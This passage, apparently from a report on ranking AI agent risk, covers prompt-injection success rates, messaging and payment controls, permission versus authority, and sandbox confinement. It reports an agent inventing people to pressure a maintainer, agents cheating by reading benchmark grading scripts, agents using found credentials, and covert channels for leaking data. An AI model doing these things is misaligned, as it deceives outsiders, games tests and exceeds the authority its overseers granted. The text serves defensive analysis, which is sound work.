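For Opus 4.6, the success of prompt injection seemed to depend heavily on the kind of agent. Superalign's *Claude Opus prompt injection* cites Anthropic tests in which no attack succeeded against a coding agent even after 200 attempts, while 78.6% succeeded against an agent operating a screen without safeguards when attackers had 200 attempts. By Mythos Preview, the rates for operating a screen and a browser had both fallen below 1%. For coding, Digital Applied (2026) quotes a rate of 0.41% for Claude Fable 5, released in June, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8. The later system card for Opus 5 reports that the model's largest gains in agent safety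 were in resisting injection across coding, computer use and browser use.

Not every developer's models have improved as much. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 attack scenarios ten times each against Claude Code and Codex, both with the same browser tools:

| Model | Full access | Automatic approval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

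Automatic approval stopped more than two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. Almost no attacks on the Claude models succeeded even without it. Anthropic paid for the test, and the attacks came from work against an older Claude model. OpenAI has since released a new version of its reviewer, so the gap between the companies may have changed. The test also left out the safeguards in each company's browser extension.

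These results don't suggest that agents become easier to hijack as they move up from tier 1 to tier 3. The rates in Gray Swan's competition are close to the 1.5% to 4% that OpenAI measured for text attacks on deep research before adding safeguards, though the two sets of tests used different attacks and models.

The tiers differ more clearly in what an attacker gains. A hijacked search assistant on public pages usually just gives a false answer. A hijacked coding agent in the competition could put a hidden weakness into a company's software, and an agent in a logged-in browser could use any account the user had open. Even a 0.5% attack success rate is serious for an agent with that much access, particularly if it reads thousands of emails and web pages a day.

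The ranking still treats tier 3 as a single level, although the agents in it pose very different risks. A coding agent poses little more risk than code in a sandbox if the operating system confines it to one folder, it has no network connection, and every earlier version of its files is saved. An agent in its owner's everyday browser can read their mail and reset their passwords.

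## Sending messages and making payments

The top two tiers affect outsiders, such as a stranger who receives an email or a shop that ships an order. These outsiders did not choose to deal with an AI system and may not know that they are doing so. Someone falsely accused in an agent's email never agreed to that risk, whereas an owner whose files are ruined by an agent had decided to install it.

A bank can cap the amount of a payment, but nobody can cap the consequences of an email in the same way. The ranking still puts payments above messages, presumably because lost money is an obvious harm.

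### What a message can do

A tool for sending email has a narrow interface but much broader effects. It is a typed tool because it has a fixed name, takes two inputs (the recipient and the body), and does one kind of thing.

The simplest risk is disclosure. An agent can copy anything in its context into an email, so it can leak private information even without an attacker. If it picks the wrong "Anna" from an address book, it could send a list of salaries to another company, and the sender can't undo the disclosure.

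A message can also commit its sender. If an agent writes "we accept your quote", the supplier may order materials that afternoon, and an exchange of emails can be enough to form a contract. Blaming the software may not help. *AI Agents Payment Authority Pushed by Walmart and Banks* (Cross, 2026) reports that a tribunal rejected Air Canada's defence that its chatbot had acted independently.

Finally, an agent can send a message to get someone else to do what it has no tool for. Suppose an agent that can send email from a manager's account, but cannot make payments, asks the accounts department to pay an attached invoice that day. If a clerk pays it, a tier 4 system has moved money. Fraudsters have long impersonated managers to get such payments, and an agent writing from the manager's real account would be more convincing. The agent only has permission to send messages, but its authority includes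 whatever the recipients do in response.

### An agent that pressured a maintainer

In a test run by the UK AI Security Institute, for example, an agent invented several people to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project. Anyone can propose a change to such a project, but a maintainer has to accept it. The agent didn't have permission to accept changes itself, so it tried to persuade the maintainer.

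The maintainer refused, so the attempt shows that an agent may use messages as a substitute for a permission it lacks, but not that this often works. The outcome depended on the judgment of an outsider who had not agreed to take part in a test.

Agents could use phone calls for the same purpose. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that some US banks have tracked agents contacting their call centres. A bank can block an agent from its website, but an employee who believes the caller is a customer might still change an address or reset a password. The evidence is thin because Mills does not name the sources or report what the agents asked for.

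The recipient may also be another agent, and any message to an agent could be a prompt injection. A person who gets a strange request can call a colleague to check it, but an AI assistant might simply carry it out, as some of OpenAI's agents did in July when they trusted one another's notes.

### Whether messaging is a general-purpose tool

Messaging tools have the form of typed tools, but there is good reason to treat them as general-purpose tools, like a shell. A person may carry out instructions sent by email, much as a computer carries out commands entered in a shell. The possible effects depend on what the person or computer can do, so it is hard to tell from the tool's inputs what those effects could be.

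Sending messages is a less reliable way to get something done than using a shell, because people can refuse a request, while a computer generally runs the commands it's given. But an agent can write to a thousand people in the time it takes one of them to answer, and it may need only one to agree.

Another objection is that a chatbot's user may also act on what it writes, so by this argument every chatbot would have a general-purpose tool. But a chatbot reaches one person, who asked for its advice and knows where the advice came from. An agent with an open mailbox can choose whom it writes to, including people who can do things its user can't, such as a bank clerk or a database administrator.

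Messaging is general-purpose if the agent can write anything to anyone, but an operator can make it much narrower. For example, a restaurant's booking assistant might be able to send only the sentence "Your table is booked for" followed by a time, and only to the person who made the booking. It could still get the time wrong, but it couldn't leak a customer list or pressure anybody.

Another option is to require approval before the agent sends each message, while letting it draft whatever it likes. OpenAI's security guide describes an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Approval can stop a bad reply from going out, but the agent has already read sensitive records by then, and approval does not prevent it from disclosing them by another route, such as a web request.

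### How an agent pays with signed mandates

Online payment systems are designed for a person to press the "buy" button. If an agent presses it, the shop and the bank can't tell whether the user wanted the purchase, or the agent misunderstood the request or followed instructions on a malicious web page. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to give them evidence of what the user authorized. Working groups at the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, are developing it further.

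The protocol uses mandates, which are records of what a user has authorised. Each has a digital signature, a code that others can use to check that nobody has altered the record. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two types. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the shop checks it. A payment mandate covers how the agent may pay, and the companies handling the money check it. Either type can be open, setting conditions for a future purchase, or closed, applying to one final basket.

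AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who wants a pair of shoes once the price drops below $100 and doesn't want to be asked again. The purchase would go like this:

1. The agent repeats back what it thinks it should buy and drafts open mandates with the user's conditions, such as the product, the price limit and which card to use.
2. A separate screen shows these conditions to the user, who approves them with a check such as a fingerprint. No language model may run this screen, so the agent cannot alter what the user sees. The signed mandates name the agent's own cryptographic key, so that another agent can't use them.
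3. The price falls to $95. The shop sends the agent a signed checkout that lists the shoes and the price.
4. The agent creates closed mandates for this checkout and signs them with its key.
5. The agent sends both payment mandates, open and closed, to the credential provider, which is the company that holds the user's card details. The provider checks the purchase against the user's conditions and, if it fits, releases a payment credential.
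6. The shop makes its own check, using the checkout mandates. Its payment processor confirms that the credential is meant for this purchase and takes the money, and the companies issue signed receipts.

Every check has to run in ordinary code with fixed rules. If a hostile web page manipulates the agent into trying to buy a $400 pair instead, the agent can request the money, but the credential provider's code rejects the request because it exceeds the $100 limit. The protocol doesn't depend on the agent being trustworthy, and the specification treats it as a potential attacker.

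If the user is present, they see the final basket and approve it directly, so there are no open mandates. A shop can also require this direct approval when the user is away, for example if the request doesn't identify a particular product.

One rule in the specification does rely on the agent. To prevent several purchases under one open mandate, the agent must not present that mandate again unless the previous attempt was rejected. A manipulated agent might ignore this rule, but a credential provider that kept its own record of used mandates would not have to rely on the agent to follow it.

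### Caps, allowlists and approval thresholds

Older controls can provide much of the same protection. The simplest is a substitute card number. The bank can make it expire after one purchase or decline any charge above a set amount, so a thief who steals the number gets little. According to Cross, the payments processor FIS proposed virtual cards for agents in October 2026, with spending limits, expiry dates and merchant allowlists. A merchant allowlist restricts the card to named shops, so an agent that is tricked by a fake shop can't pay it.

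An approval threshold lets an agent make small purchases on its own but requires a person to approve larger ones. It needs a limit on total spending as well. If purchases above $60 require approval, an agent could split a $300 order into six orders of $50 and place them all without approval, perhaps only because the shop offered free delivery on each.

All these limits have to be enforced where the agent can't change or bypass them. Safahi (2026), drawing on a career in payments, writes in *Capability Is Not Permission* that "a limit the agent is asked to respect is a suggestion." For example, a prompt injection could override an instruction in the prompt to spend no more than $50. A $50 limit set at the bank would still hold, because the bank declines payments over the limit regardless of the agent's prompt.

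Safahi complains that most agent products lack controls that company card programmes have had for thirty years. The criticism was fair in October, but some of the largest companies have since announced or released such controls.

### ChatGPT Wallet and Walmart's agent profiles

In June 2026, Visa and OpenAI announced that users would be able to set spending caps, merchant restrictions and approval requirements for their agents, and that Visa would handle refunds and disputes, according to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026). The card credentials would be tied to one agent, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay*.

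ChatGPT Wallet, as launched in November, is stricter. The agent can choose a product, but OpenAI requires the user to pass a security check, such as a fingerprint scan, for every purchase. Each approval creates a record of what the user allowed. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* that the substitute card number has its own security code and expiry date.

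On Feng and colleagues' scale of autonomy, this makes the user an approver for every purchase. The check may also work better than permission prompts do for coding agents, because most people buy only a few things a week and don't have to judge fifty prompts in a session. According to Constantin, OpenAI expects users to eventually hand over purchases entirely, within limits on spending, categories or time periods.

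Walmart's *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (2026) announced Agent Profiles and an Agent Gateway on 21 October. Customers will be able to approve every purchase themselves or let an agent buy without approval up to a limit they set, according to The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* (2026). The profiles will also keep an agent's purchases separate from the customer's own orders. The gateway will let agents connect to the shop directly instead of using the ordinary website, which Walmart considers slow and error-prone for them. EconoTimes' *Walmart Prepares AI Shopping Gateway With Customer Purchase Controls* (2026) reports that the gateway would start as a test for developers and that the profiles were due within a month.

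Other companies block agents. Amazon stops outside agents from buying on its site, and United Airlines announced in November that it would stop them from booking tickets. Shops willing to sell to agents may still turn them away by accident, because many have spent years training their fraud filters to stop automated buyers. Pogorelec points out that these filters may reject a valid card. OpenAI has asked shops to recognise Web Bot Auth, a method for bots to sign their requests so that sites can verify who sent them.

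### Banks that block outside agents

Banks are more cautious than shops. Mills reports that Morgan Stanley, JPMorgan, Bank of America, Citi and the brokerage Charles Schwab have all blocked or restricted outside agents. Customers typically give these agents their username and password, which most banks' rules forbid. Bank staff often cannot tell whether an agent is following the customer's instructions, or even whether they are dealing with an agent.

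A bank cannot treat a transaction as unauthorised if the customer shared the login, according to an industry source in Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026). A customer who gives an agent a bank account password therefore exposes more money than one who gives it a substitute card, and may have less protection if something goes wrong.

It is unclear how common the problem is. Unnamed sources told Mills that some agents appeared to act independently of their users, but Morgan Stanley denied seeing any rogue agents on its platforms. Schwab's chief executive receives a daily count of blocked agents and says "it's not many". The banks may also have commercial reasons to keep other companies' agents away from their customers.

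Most banks are willing to let agents read account information, or are moving towards it. They already let budgeting apps do so. Their policy follows the tiers, since it allows reading and forbids payments. This makes sense for a bank, which may have to deal with a bad transfer, but it offers less protection to a customer whose agent reads a bank statement and then emails it to a stranger.

### The invoice agent

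All the payment controls described so far determine whether an agent may make a particular payment. OpenAI's guide gives an example in which the agent has permission to pay but should still stop.

Suppose a company's invoice-processing agent detects that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. The agent needs the service to finish its work, so it tries to renew the subscription. If the supplier is on the approved list and the price is below the limit, every payment control would allow the renewal. But renewing means agreeing to a contract, and nobody gave the agent that task.

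OpenAI compares three ways of handling the renewal. An employee would recognise it as a new commitment and ask a manager. Conventional software would stop, because the renewal matches none of its rules. An agent may pay, reasoning that the renewal helps with its task. OpenAI recommends limiting the agent's authority to its task and requiring separate approval for new commitments, while routine invoices go through as usual.

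This is harder to enforce than a spending cap. A bank's computer can check a payment against a limit, but it can't easily distinguish a payment for last month's service from one that commits the company to another year. The company could require a matching purchase order for every payment. That would block the renewal, which nobody ordered, but it would also block some legitimate invoices because someone forgot to create a purchase order.

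An agent can also make bad decisions while staying within its task. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, imagines an agent with $5,000 to book a family holiday. It books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel forty minutes from the beach. Every payment is authorised, and every company delivers what the agent ordered. A signed mandate would prove what the user had approved, but not that the agent had understood it.

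Wagman proposes that mandates also include priorities and conditions for asking the user, such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me". That condition would have stopped the flight booking, provided the airline labelled its fares properly. Preventing the hotel booking would have been harder, because the user would have had to think of the distance to the beach beforehand, and people often discover what they want from a holiday by looking at the options. In both examples, the agent had permission to spend money, but a person still needed to make the decision.

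### A $50 card and an open mailbox

Suppose one agent has a card that works at only one grocery shop and has a total spending limit of $50. Another has no payment tool but can email anyone from its owner's work account. The ranking puts the first agent in tier 5 and the second in tier 4.

If the first agent fails completely, its owner loses $50 and may receive unwanted groceries. The second could send a client's medical records to a newspaper, accept a contract worth $500,000, or ask the accounts department to pay a thief. Most such agents will do none of these things, but nobody can say in advance how large the loss could be.

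The $50 limit is less reassuring if it applies to each purchase, since an agent could still make twenty purchases a day and spend $1,000. An agent can also use a capped card to take on a larger obligation. If it pays $10 for the first month of a year's contract that then charges $200 a month, the card will decline the later charges, but the card's owner may still owe $2,200. The risk also depends on where the agent can shop. At a cloud-computing company, it could spend $50 on a server with an internet connection and run code outside its own sandbox, while a grocery shop offers few such opportunities.

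It would be unfair to compare only a restricted payment tool with an unrestricted mail tool. The table includes both kinds of each:

| Tool | Largest direct loss | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Card limited to $50 in total at one grocery shop | $50 | Return the goods or, in some cases, dispute the charge |
| Card without a special cap | The card's credit limit | The same |
| Cryptocurrency wallet holding $50 | $50 | Ask the recipient to send it back |
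| Cryptocurrency wallet holding the owner's savings | All the savings | The same |
| Email to the owner only | No direct loss, though the owner may act on a false message | Check the message before acting |
| Email to anyone | No fixed limit | Send a correction, which may come too late |

How a tool is restricted affects its danger more than whether it makes payments or sends messages. Still, the harm from payments is easier to cap, because halving a spending limit halves the most an agent can lose. Safahi suggests limiting the number of messages too, which would help against spam, but one email can do as much damage as a hundred. To limit the harm from messages, an operator has to restrict who receives them or what they contain, and most of the tool's usefulness comes from letting the agent choose both.

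Each tier can also lead to the other. An email can cause a payment, as in the clerk's case, and a payment can buy messages. Fortune (2026) describes Mastercard's plan to let agents buy services for businesses, such as an advertising campaign for a coffee shop. An agent with an advertising budget but no email tool could reach more strangers than most people reach by email.

### Card disputes and cryptocurrency transfers

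When a user pays by card, the shop requests the money and the card company can later take it back. ChatGPT Wallet keeps the card's protections for eligible disputes, such as those over a defective item. In a dispute, AP2's signed mandates and receipts can serve as evidence of what the user approved and what the shop agreed to sell.

In a cryptocurrency transfer, the owner's software sends the money directly. Once the network has confirmed the transfer, no card company can reverse it. Some companies that issue digital currencies can freeze stolen funds, but a thief may have moved the money by then. A signed mandate could still prove that the agent broke its instructions, but that proof is much less useful if nobody can return the money.

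AP2's first version supports card payments, and its developers plan to add bank transfers and digital currencies. Their code samples already include an unattended purchase through x402, a protocol for cryptocurrency payments. Cryptocurrency transfers are final, so the controls have to apply before the money is sent. An operator can keep only a small balance in the agent's wallet and restrict payments to approved addresses, much like capping a card and limiting it to approved merchants. For most purposes, a wallet holding $50 is therefore safer than an uncapped card.

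If a customer disputes a purchase that an agent made by mistake and gets a refund, the loss may fall on the shop, even though the shop did nothing wrong and may not have known it was selling to an agent. According to Cross, card rules written for human buyers generally hold the merchant responsible for disputed agent purchases.

Existing rules don't clearly settle who should pay for a purchase like Wagman's holiday, which was authorised and delivered but unwanted. It could be the user who gave vague instructions, the developer whose model misread them, or the shop whose own agent negotiated worse terms. Wagman suggests assigning the loss in advance to whoever can prevent it most cheaply. Card companies did something similar when they made businesses that hadn't adopted chip technology pay for certain kinds of fraud. Wagman argues that the companies now writing standards for agent payments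 are poorly placed to assign the loss, because each wants someone else to bear it.

### Whether payments belong at the top

The best argument for the present order is that payments attract thieves. An attacker who hijacks a payment tool gets the money immediately, while one who hijacks a mailbox usually needs a second victim to respond. Stein found many public servers that can execute payments, and most of their users may not have set a sensible spending cap. A regulator who knew only that a system could make payments would have good reason to apply strict rules.

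A spending limit is one of the easiest safeguards for regulators to inspect because it is a number in a bank's or shop's system. If the limit covers total spending and the agent can't change it, and the merchant sells nothing dangerous, the system poses less risk than a browser logged in to its owner's accounts, two tiers below, or a system that can message anyone.

An agent that can send unlimited, irreversible payments to any recipient therefore belongs at the top, but payments as a category do not. An agent that can send any message to any person belongs close to the top. Systems that can make payments could still be placed at the top by default, and moved lower if their developers can show an enforced limit.

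The current tier order gives developers the wrong incentive. Setting up ChatGPT Wallet moves a dot from tier 4 to tier 5, although its owner must approve each purchase with a check the dot can't perform. If the owner then let it send emails to strangers without approval, the risk would rise considerably without changing the tier.

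## Whether a code interpreter makes the tiers meaningless

The ranking puts sandboxed code execution second from the bottom, but one could argue that it belongs at the top:

1. Code can do whatever software can do.
2. Software sends emails, makes payments and controls computers.
3. So a system that can run code can do all of these things, whichever tools its developer left out.

If this is right, every system with a code interpreter or a shell would be in tier 5, next to an agent that holds its owner's credit card, and a developer who removed the payment tool from such a system would have achieved nothing. The tiers would separate only systems made of typed tools, even though Stein's download counts show that general-purpose tools are becoming more popular.

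The first premise is nearly true. Cheng and colleagues call bash, a widely used Linux shell, a "meta-tool" because a model can use it to install programs and write new tools. The second premise is true, since a payment tool is a short program that sends a request to a payment company.

The conclusion still doesn't follow. Suppose a model writes a correct ten-line program that emails a supplier. In a container without a network connection, the program fails as soon as it tries to contact the mail server. With a connection but no password, it reaches the server, which refuses to send mail for an unknown user. The same ten lines would work on a computer that had both. The argument therefore needs another premise:

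- The code can reach the services in question and present credentials that they accept.

This premise is true of only some systems, so whether a code interpreter makes the tiers meaningless depends on each system's environment. The premise is harder to check than it looks, because a program can sometimes use another program's connection or password.

### Permission and authority

PocketOS's agent had no tool for deleting databases, but it had the authority to delete one. The distinction between permission and authority comes from computer security research.

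In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro illustrate the distinction between permission and authority with two programs, Alice and Bob. Alice has permission to read a certain file and Bob does not, but Alice's code sends Bob a copy of whatever she reads, so Bob has the authority to learn the file's contents. To work out Bob's authority, one has to know both the permissions, which can be looked up in a table, and how Alice behaves.

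The computer scientist Alan Karp gives an everyday example in a mailing-list discussion that began with Nicol's *Permity* (2026). Only the administrator and the web server have permission to read the file that contains a site's home page, but the server shows its contents to every visitor. A list of permissions would therefore wrongly suggest that the file is a safe place for secrets. Karp adds that a program's authority changes when a service it uses starts to behave differently, even if its permissions stay the same. If a company's chat service began forwarding certain messages to customers, every agent that could post in the chat could write to customers, even though the agents' lists of tools had not changed.

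Programs often get far more authority than their task requires. Miller and Shapiro compare two Unix commands that copy a file. The command "cp foo.txt bar.txt" gives the copying program two file names, so the program must be able to open any file the user might have named. With "cat < foo.txt > bar.txt", the shell opens the two files first and passes them to the program, which could do its job with access to nothing else.

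An agent's shell usually works in the first way. According to Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, it inherits whatever credentials and network access exist where it runs. Goel gave an agent based on GPT-5.1 tools for reading files, writing files, running shell commands, making web requests and starting a pipeline, which is an automated series of scripts that tests and releases software. The agent faced four risky situations, ten times each, without protections:

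- In four of ten runs, it used the shell for a task that needed only the file tools.
- In nine, it followed hostile instructions in a file.
- In all ten, it accessed secrets stored in the shell's environment.
- In all ten, a pipeline script sent secrets out.

The test is small, and Goel designed the situations to bring out these risks, so the rates may differ greatly in real products. The result about stored secrets should generalise better than the others, because any command normally inherits the environment variables of the shell that runs it.

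### Reaching a service through another program

The first half of the missing premise is about connections. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), the computer scientist Butler Lampson asked how someone could use a stranger's program on private data without the program passing the data to the stranger. He listed several ways the data could get out. The program could save it in a file for the stranger to collect, send a message, or encode it in the bill for its services. It could also alternate between computing and using the disk, so that another program could read the pattern from how slowly the machine was running. Lampson called this a covert channel because nobody intended it for communication.

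One sure way to confine a program is to forbid it to call any other program. Lampson considers this impractical because even reading a file involves a call to the operating system. The alternative is a rule Lampson names transitivity, which requires any program that a confined program calls to be either trusted or confined as well.

By Lampson's rule, an interpreter is offline only if every service it can contact is also offline or can withstand attempts to misuse it. OpenAI's July sandbox failed this test. OpenAI had confined the agents but not the package service they could call, and it was wrong to trust that service.

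Covert channels matter more for secrecy than for the tiers. An agent might signal a customer's account number by varying its use of the processor, but it can't make a purchase that way unless someone outside is watching for the signal and can pay. Lampson accepts that closing every covert channel may be impractical and suggests limiting how much information they can carry.

### Using another program's credentials

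The second half of the premise concerns credentials. An accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, shows why keeping passwords out of a sandbox may not be enough. Hardy describes it as a nearly true story in the 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*.

Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run. The compiler recorded statistics in a file in a protected directory, so the company gave it permission to write there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records with debugging output.

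Hardy traces the accident to the compiler's two sources of authority. The compiler wrote statistics under the company's authority and debugging output under the user's, but it had no way to specify to the operating system which authority applied. The code for debugging output was correct when the programmers wrote it, but it became dangerous when someone later gave the compiler an extra permission.

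A sandboxed agent can take the user's place in this story. Goel describes an agent that runs in a restricted container but can start a software pipeline. The pipeline runs elsewhere, with credentials for the company's live systems. If the agent can also write the scripts that the pipeline runs, it can use those credentials without seeing them. Its tool list would contain only one typed tool, "run_pipeline", and an auditor would not find the credentials in the container.

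### When a tier is sound

These cases suggest a more exact way to describe what a system can do. A toolset's authority in an environment is the set of all effects that some sequence of calls to its tools could cause there. The environment includes network connections, stored credentials and other programs within reach. A sequence of calls may include writing a program and running it.

The definition should count only effects that can occur before a person outside the system makes another decision, as OpenAI's "maximum completed effect" does. Otherwise, a chatbot would count as having the authority to do anything it could persuade its user to do.

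Let A(T, E) be the authority of toolset T in environment E. A tier is sound if, for every T and E that the tier admits, A(T, E) contains no effect that belongs to a higher tier. An auditor who knows that a system is in a sound tier can rule out all higher-tier effects.

Tier 3 is not sound, because a browser logged in to webmail can send messages. Tier 2 is not sound either if it includes every interpreter whose operator calls it sandboxed, but it comes much closer to being sound if it includes only interpreters with no connections or credentials.

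Calculating A(T, E) exactly is usually out of the question, since it depends on how every program within reach will behave. Miller (2006), in *Robust Composition*, compares several ways to judge whether one program could ever affect another. Applied to agents, four of them look like this:

| What the auditor examines | Difficulty | Can it miss a danger? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's current permissions | Trivial | Yes |
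| The agent's exact authority | Intractable | No |
| An upper limit based on connections alone, which assumes that any program within reach might help the agent | Easy | No, but it rejects many harmless systems |
| An upper limit that also takes account of how some of those programs are known to behave | Harder, but often feasible | No, and it rejects fewer harmless systems |

Classifying a system by its list of tools amounts to using the method in the first row. This method takes the least effort of the four, but it is the only one that can misclassify a dangerous system as safe. Miller favours the method in the last row because an upper limit on a system's authority is enough to rule out an effect.

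### What no algorithm can decide

A well-known result from *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) seems to undermine even this modest aim. The paper represents a computer system as a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each file or other object. Each cell lists rights, such as "read" or "own". A fixed set of commands can change the table. One command might let a file's owner give someone else the right to read it.

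They then asked whether any sequence of commands could put a given right into a cell that didn't have it before. They proved that no algorithm can answer this correctly for every system of this kind. The simple commands can imitate any computer program by using the table as memory, so that the right leaks exactly when the program finishes. A method for predicting leaks would therefore also predict whether any given program ever finishes, which Alan Turing had proved impossible.

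The result rules out a single method that decides the question for all systems, but not a method for a particular system or a large class of them. Miller and Shapiro point out that people often misread it as meaning that nobody can ever decide the question. Harrison and colleagues themselves compare the result to one about grammars. No algorithm can tell for every grammar whether some sentence has two readings, but designers of programming languages can prove that their own grammars are unambiguous.

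Researchers have found several restricted cases with an answer:

- Harrison and colleagues gave an algorithm for systems in which each command makes only one change to the table. They admit that such systems are not very realistic. Creating a file and becoming its owner, for instance, already takes two changes. The problem is also NP-complete, which means that every known algorithm can become impractically slow on large systems.
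- O'Reilly's *Foundational Results*, a textbook chapter, reports that Jones, Lipton and Snyder described a system in 1976 for which the time needed grows only in proportion to the system's size.

The proof for the first case contained an error that several textbooks repeated. Tripunitara and Li (2006) found and corrected the error in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, and the main result still holds.

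Their paper also gives an example of a case that is easy to decide. A user called Alice owns a file that nobody has the right to read. The only command that grants the right to read requires the person granting it to have that right already, so nobody will ever get it. The right to own, by contrast, leaks at once, because Alice gains it over any new file she creates. Tripunitara and Li also consider narrower versions of the question, including whether a particular user could ever gain a particular right over a particular object. No algorithm can answer that version for every system either, but it is the useful one for agents. An auditor might ask whether a particular agent could ever gain the right to charge a particular card.

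Nobody can predict what every program a model might write will do, but an auditor of a code interpreter only needs to know what those programs can reach. If the sandbox has a fixed set of connections and nothing inside it can add to them, every program is confined to those connections, however ingenious it is. The difficulty of prediction returns when an agent can gain permissions as it works, by finding a token, registering an account or getting help from another agent. The auditor then has to assume the worst about anything within the agent's reach. In both cases, the analysis covers only the sandbox's rules, and a flaw in the software that enforces them can still let a program out.

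### One interpreter in four environments

The table shows how the definition applies to a single tool, a Python interpreter, in four environments. Each row includes the effects in the rows above it, and all four are based on the assumption that code cannot escape the sandbox.

| Environment | Effects the code can reach | Highest tier reached |
|---|---|---|
| No network | Doing calculations, changing files in the sandbox, and producing text and files for the user | 2 |
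| One package site | Downloading software, sending the site information in its requests, and doing anything else the site allows, such as publishing a package | 2 if the site only delivers files, otherwise up to 4 |
| Open egress | Reading any public page, sending data to any server, posting messages, registering accounts, attacking other computers, and using credentials it finds | 4, or 5 if it finds a way to pay |
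| Open egress and a stored mail or payment key | Sending mail in the owner's name, or spending whatever the key allows | 4 with a mail key, 5 with a payment key |

The argument that a code interpreter makes the tiers meaningless fails completely in the first environment, because the model can write a payment program and test it against an imitation bank but can't move real money.

The second environment is harder to classify. A program could request nonexistent packages whose names have first letters that spell out a secret, and anyone reading the site's logs could then read it. A public library that lets visitors publish packages carries a greater risk, since strangers may install them, as happened with the malicious package in Anthropic's tests. An operator can avoid both problems by copying the necessary packages to an internal server that accepts no uploads, has no connections of its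 own and keeps its logs private.

Open egress supplies the first half of the missing premise and often some of the second. In Miller and Shapiro's model, a program cannot forge access to another program, but it can have any data it can work out, "whether 3 or your private key". Passwords and tokens are data, so a program on the open internet can gain authority by finding one, as OpenAI's agents did when they came across working Hugging Face credentials. It can also register a free account and use it to write to strangers. It could create a cryptocurrency wallet without asking anyone, though the wallet would be empty. The tiers collapse only partly in this environment, because the code can contact outsiders but can't yet use its owner's name or money.

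A code interpreter makes the tiers meaningless for any service whose stored key the code can read. If a developer removes the payment tool but leaves the payment key in a settings file, the code can spend as much as before. Limits attached to the key still apply, so a bank would enforce a $50 cap.

### What a fixed catalogue costs

A regulator could avoid all this by requiring developers to leave out the shell and offer only a fixed catalogue of typed tools. Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Is Bash All You Need?*, measured how much ability an agent loses that way. The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with five interfaces:

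- Typed tools. The model calls functions from the catalogue one at a time.
- Bash. The model has a shell and nothing else.
- Bash and typed tools. The model has both.
- Bash and saved tools. The model has a shell and a folder that lasts from one task to the next, and the prompt encourages it to save reusable programs there.
- Programmatic tool calling. The model writes a Python program that can call the functions in the catalogue but has no shell or other way to act.

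They used two benchmarks. TheAgentCompany simulates a software company, with a chat service, a file store, a code repository, a project tracker and 17 coworkers played by GPT-5. In one of its 174 tasks, the agent screens résumés from the file store against hiring requirements in the chat. The benchmark had no catalogue for models, so the researchers wrote 60 typed tools for it. APEX-Agents has 480 tasks from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, such as reviewing a contract or valuing a company in a spreadsheet, and comes with 20 typed tools. Both benchmarks give partial credit, and the scores are percentages:

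| Interface | TheAgentCompany, Opus 4.8 | TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.5 | APEX-Agents, Opus 4.8 | APEX-Agents, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed tools | 44.9 | 45.3 | 41.1 | 39.8 |
| Bash | 69.4 | 67.1 | 48.5 | 44.6 |
| Bash and typed tools | 67.2 | 66.3 | 47.2 | 45.5 |
| Bash and saved tools | 67.1 | 66.4 | 46.9 | 45.9 |
| Programmatic tool calling | 52.9 | 45.1 | 40.1 | 37.8 |

Agents with only bash scored 21.8 to 24.5 points higher than agents with typed tools on TheAgentCompany and 4.8 to 7.4 points higher on APEX-Agents. They also used 19% to 72% fewer tokens. On TheAgentCompany, switching Opus 4.8 from typed tools to bash raised the share of tasks it solved completely from 24.1% to 50.6% and cut the average cost per task from $1.20 to $0.37. Adding typed tools or saved tools to bash made no detectable difference to scores.

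A shell seems to help mainly with moving information between programs. On TheAgentCompany, a typical bash call combined four commands, while agents with typed tools needed a separate call for each step. The gap between the two was widest in software engineering and narrowest in corporate law, where knowing how to apply the law probably matters more than handling files.

The limited catalogue explains some of the gap. Its 60 tools covered the functions the tasks seemed to need but not everything a shell could reach, and agents with typed tools often failed because they submitted incomplete work or ran into access problems. A fuller catalogue might have narrowed the gap, but the experiment can't show by how much. A company that writes its own catalogue also faces this difficulty, because someone has to predict which functions an agent will need.

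A company doing this kind of office work could therefore lose a lot under a rule against shells, and would have a strong reason to look for a way around it. A law firm would lose much less. Newer models than these two are also now available, and Mak and colleagues warn that their recommendations may not carry over to later models.

The collapse also occurred in the experiment. Agents with only bash had no messaging tool, yet they could contact coworkers through the chat service. When they could save tools, they wrote their own chat programs, one of which they used in 69 of 348 runs. Their tool lists named a shell, but they had tier 4 effects because the shell could reach the service and log in.

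During development, some agents used their shell to cheat by extracting answers from grading scripts in the benchmark's public code repository, or by reading the files behind the simulated coworkers instead of asking the coworkers. Mak and colleagues blocked the repository and encrypted the files before the runs they report. The shell and its connections had given the agents both abilities, though nobody had intended them to have either.

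### Running code over a fixed catalogue

Programmatic tool calling is a counterexample to the argument that a code interpreter makes the tiers meaningless, because the system runs code but still can't do anything outside its catalogue of tools. Suppose the catalogue has one function for reading files and another for creating calendar events. The model can write a program that reads a thousand files and adds every deadline to the calendar, but it can't send an email.

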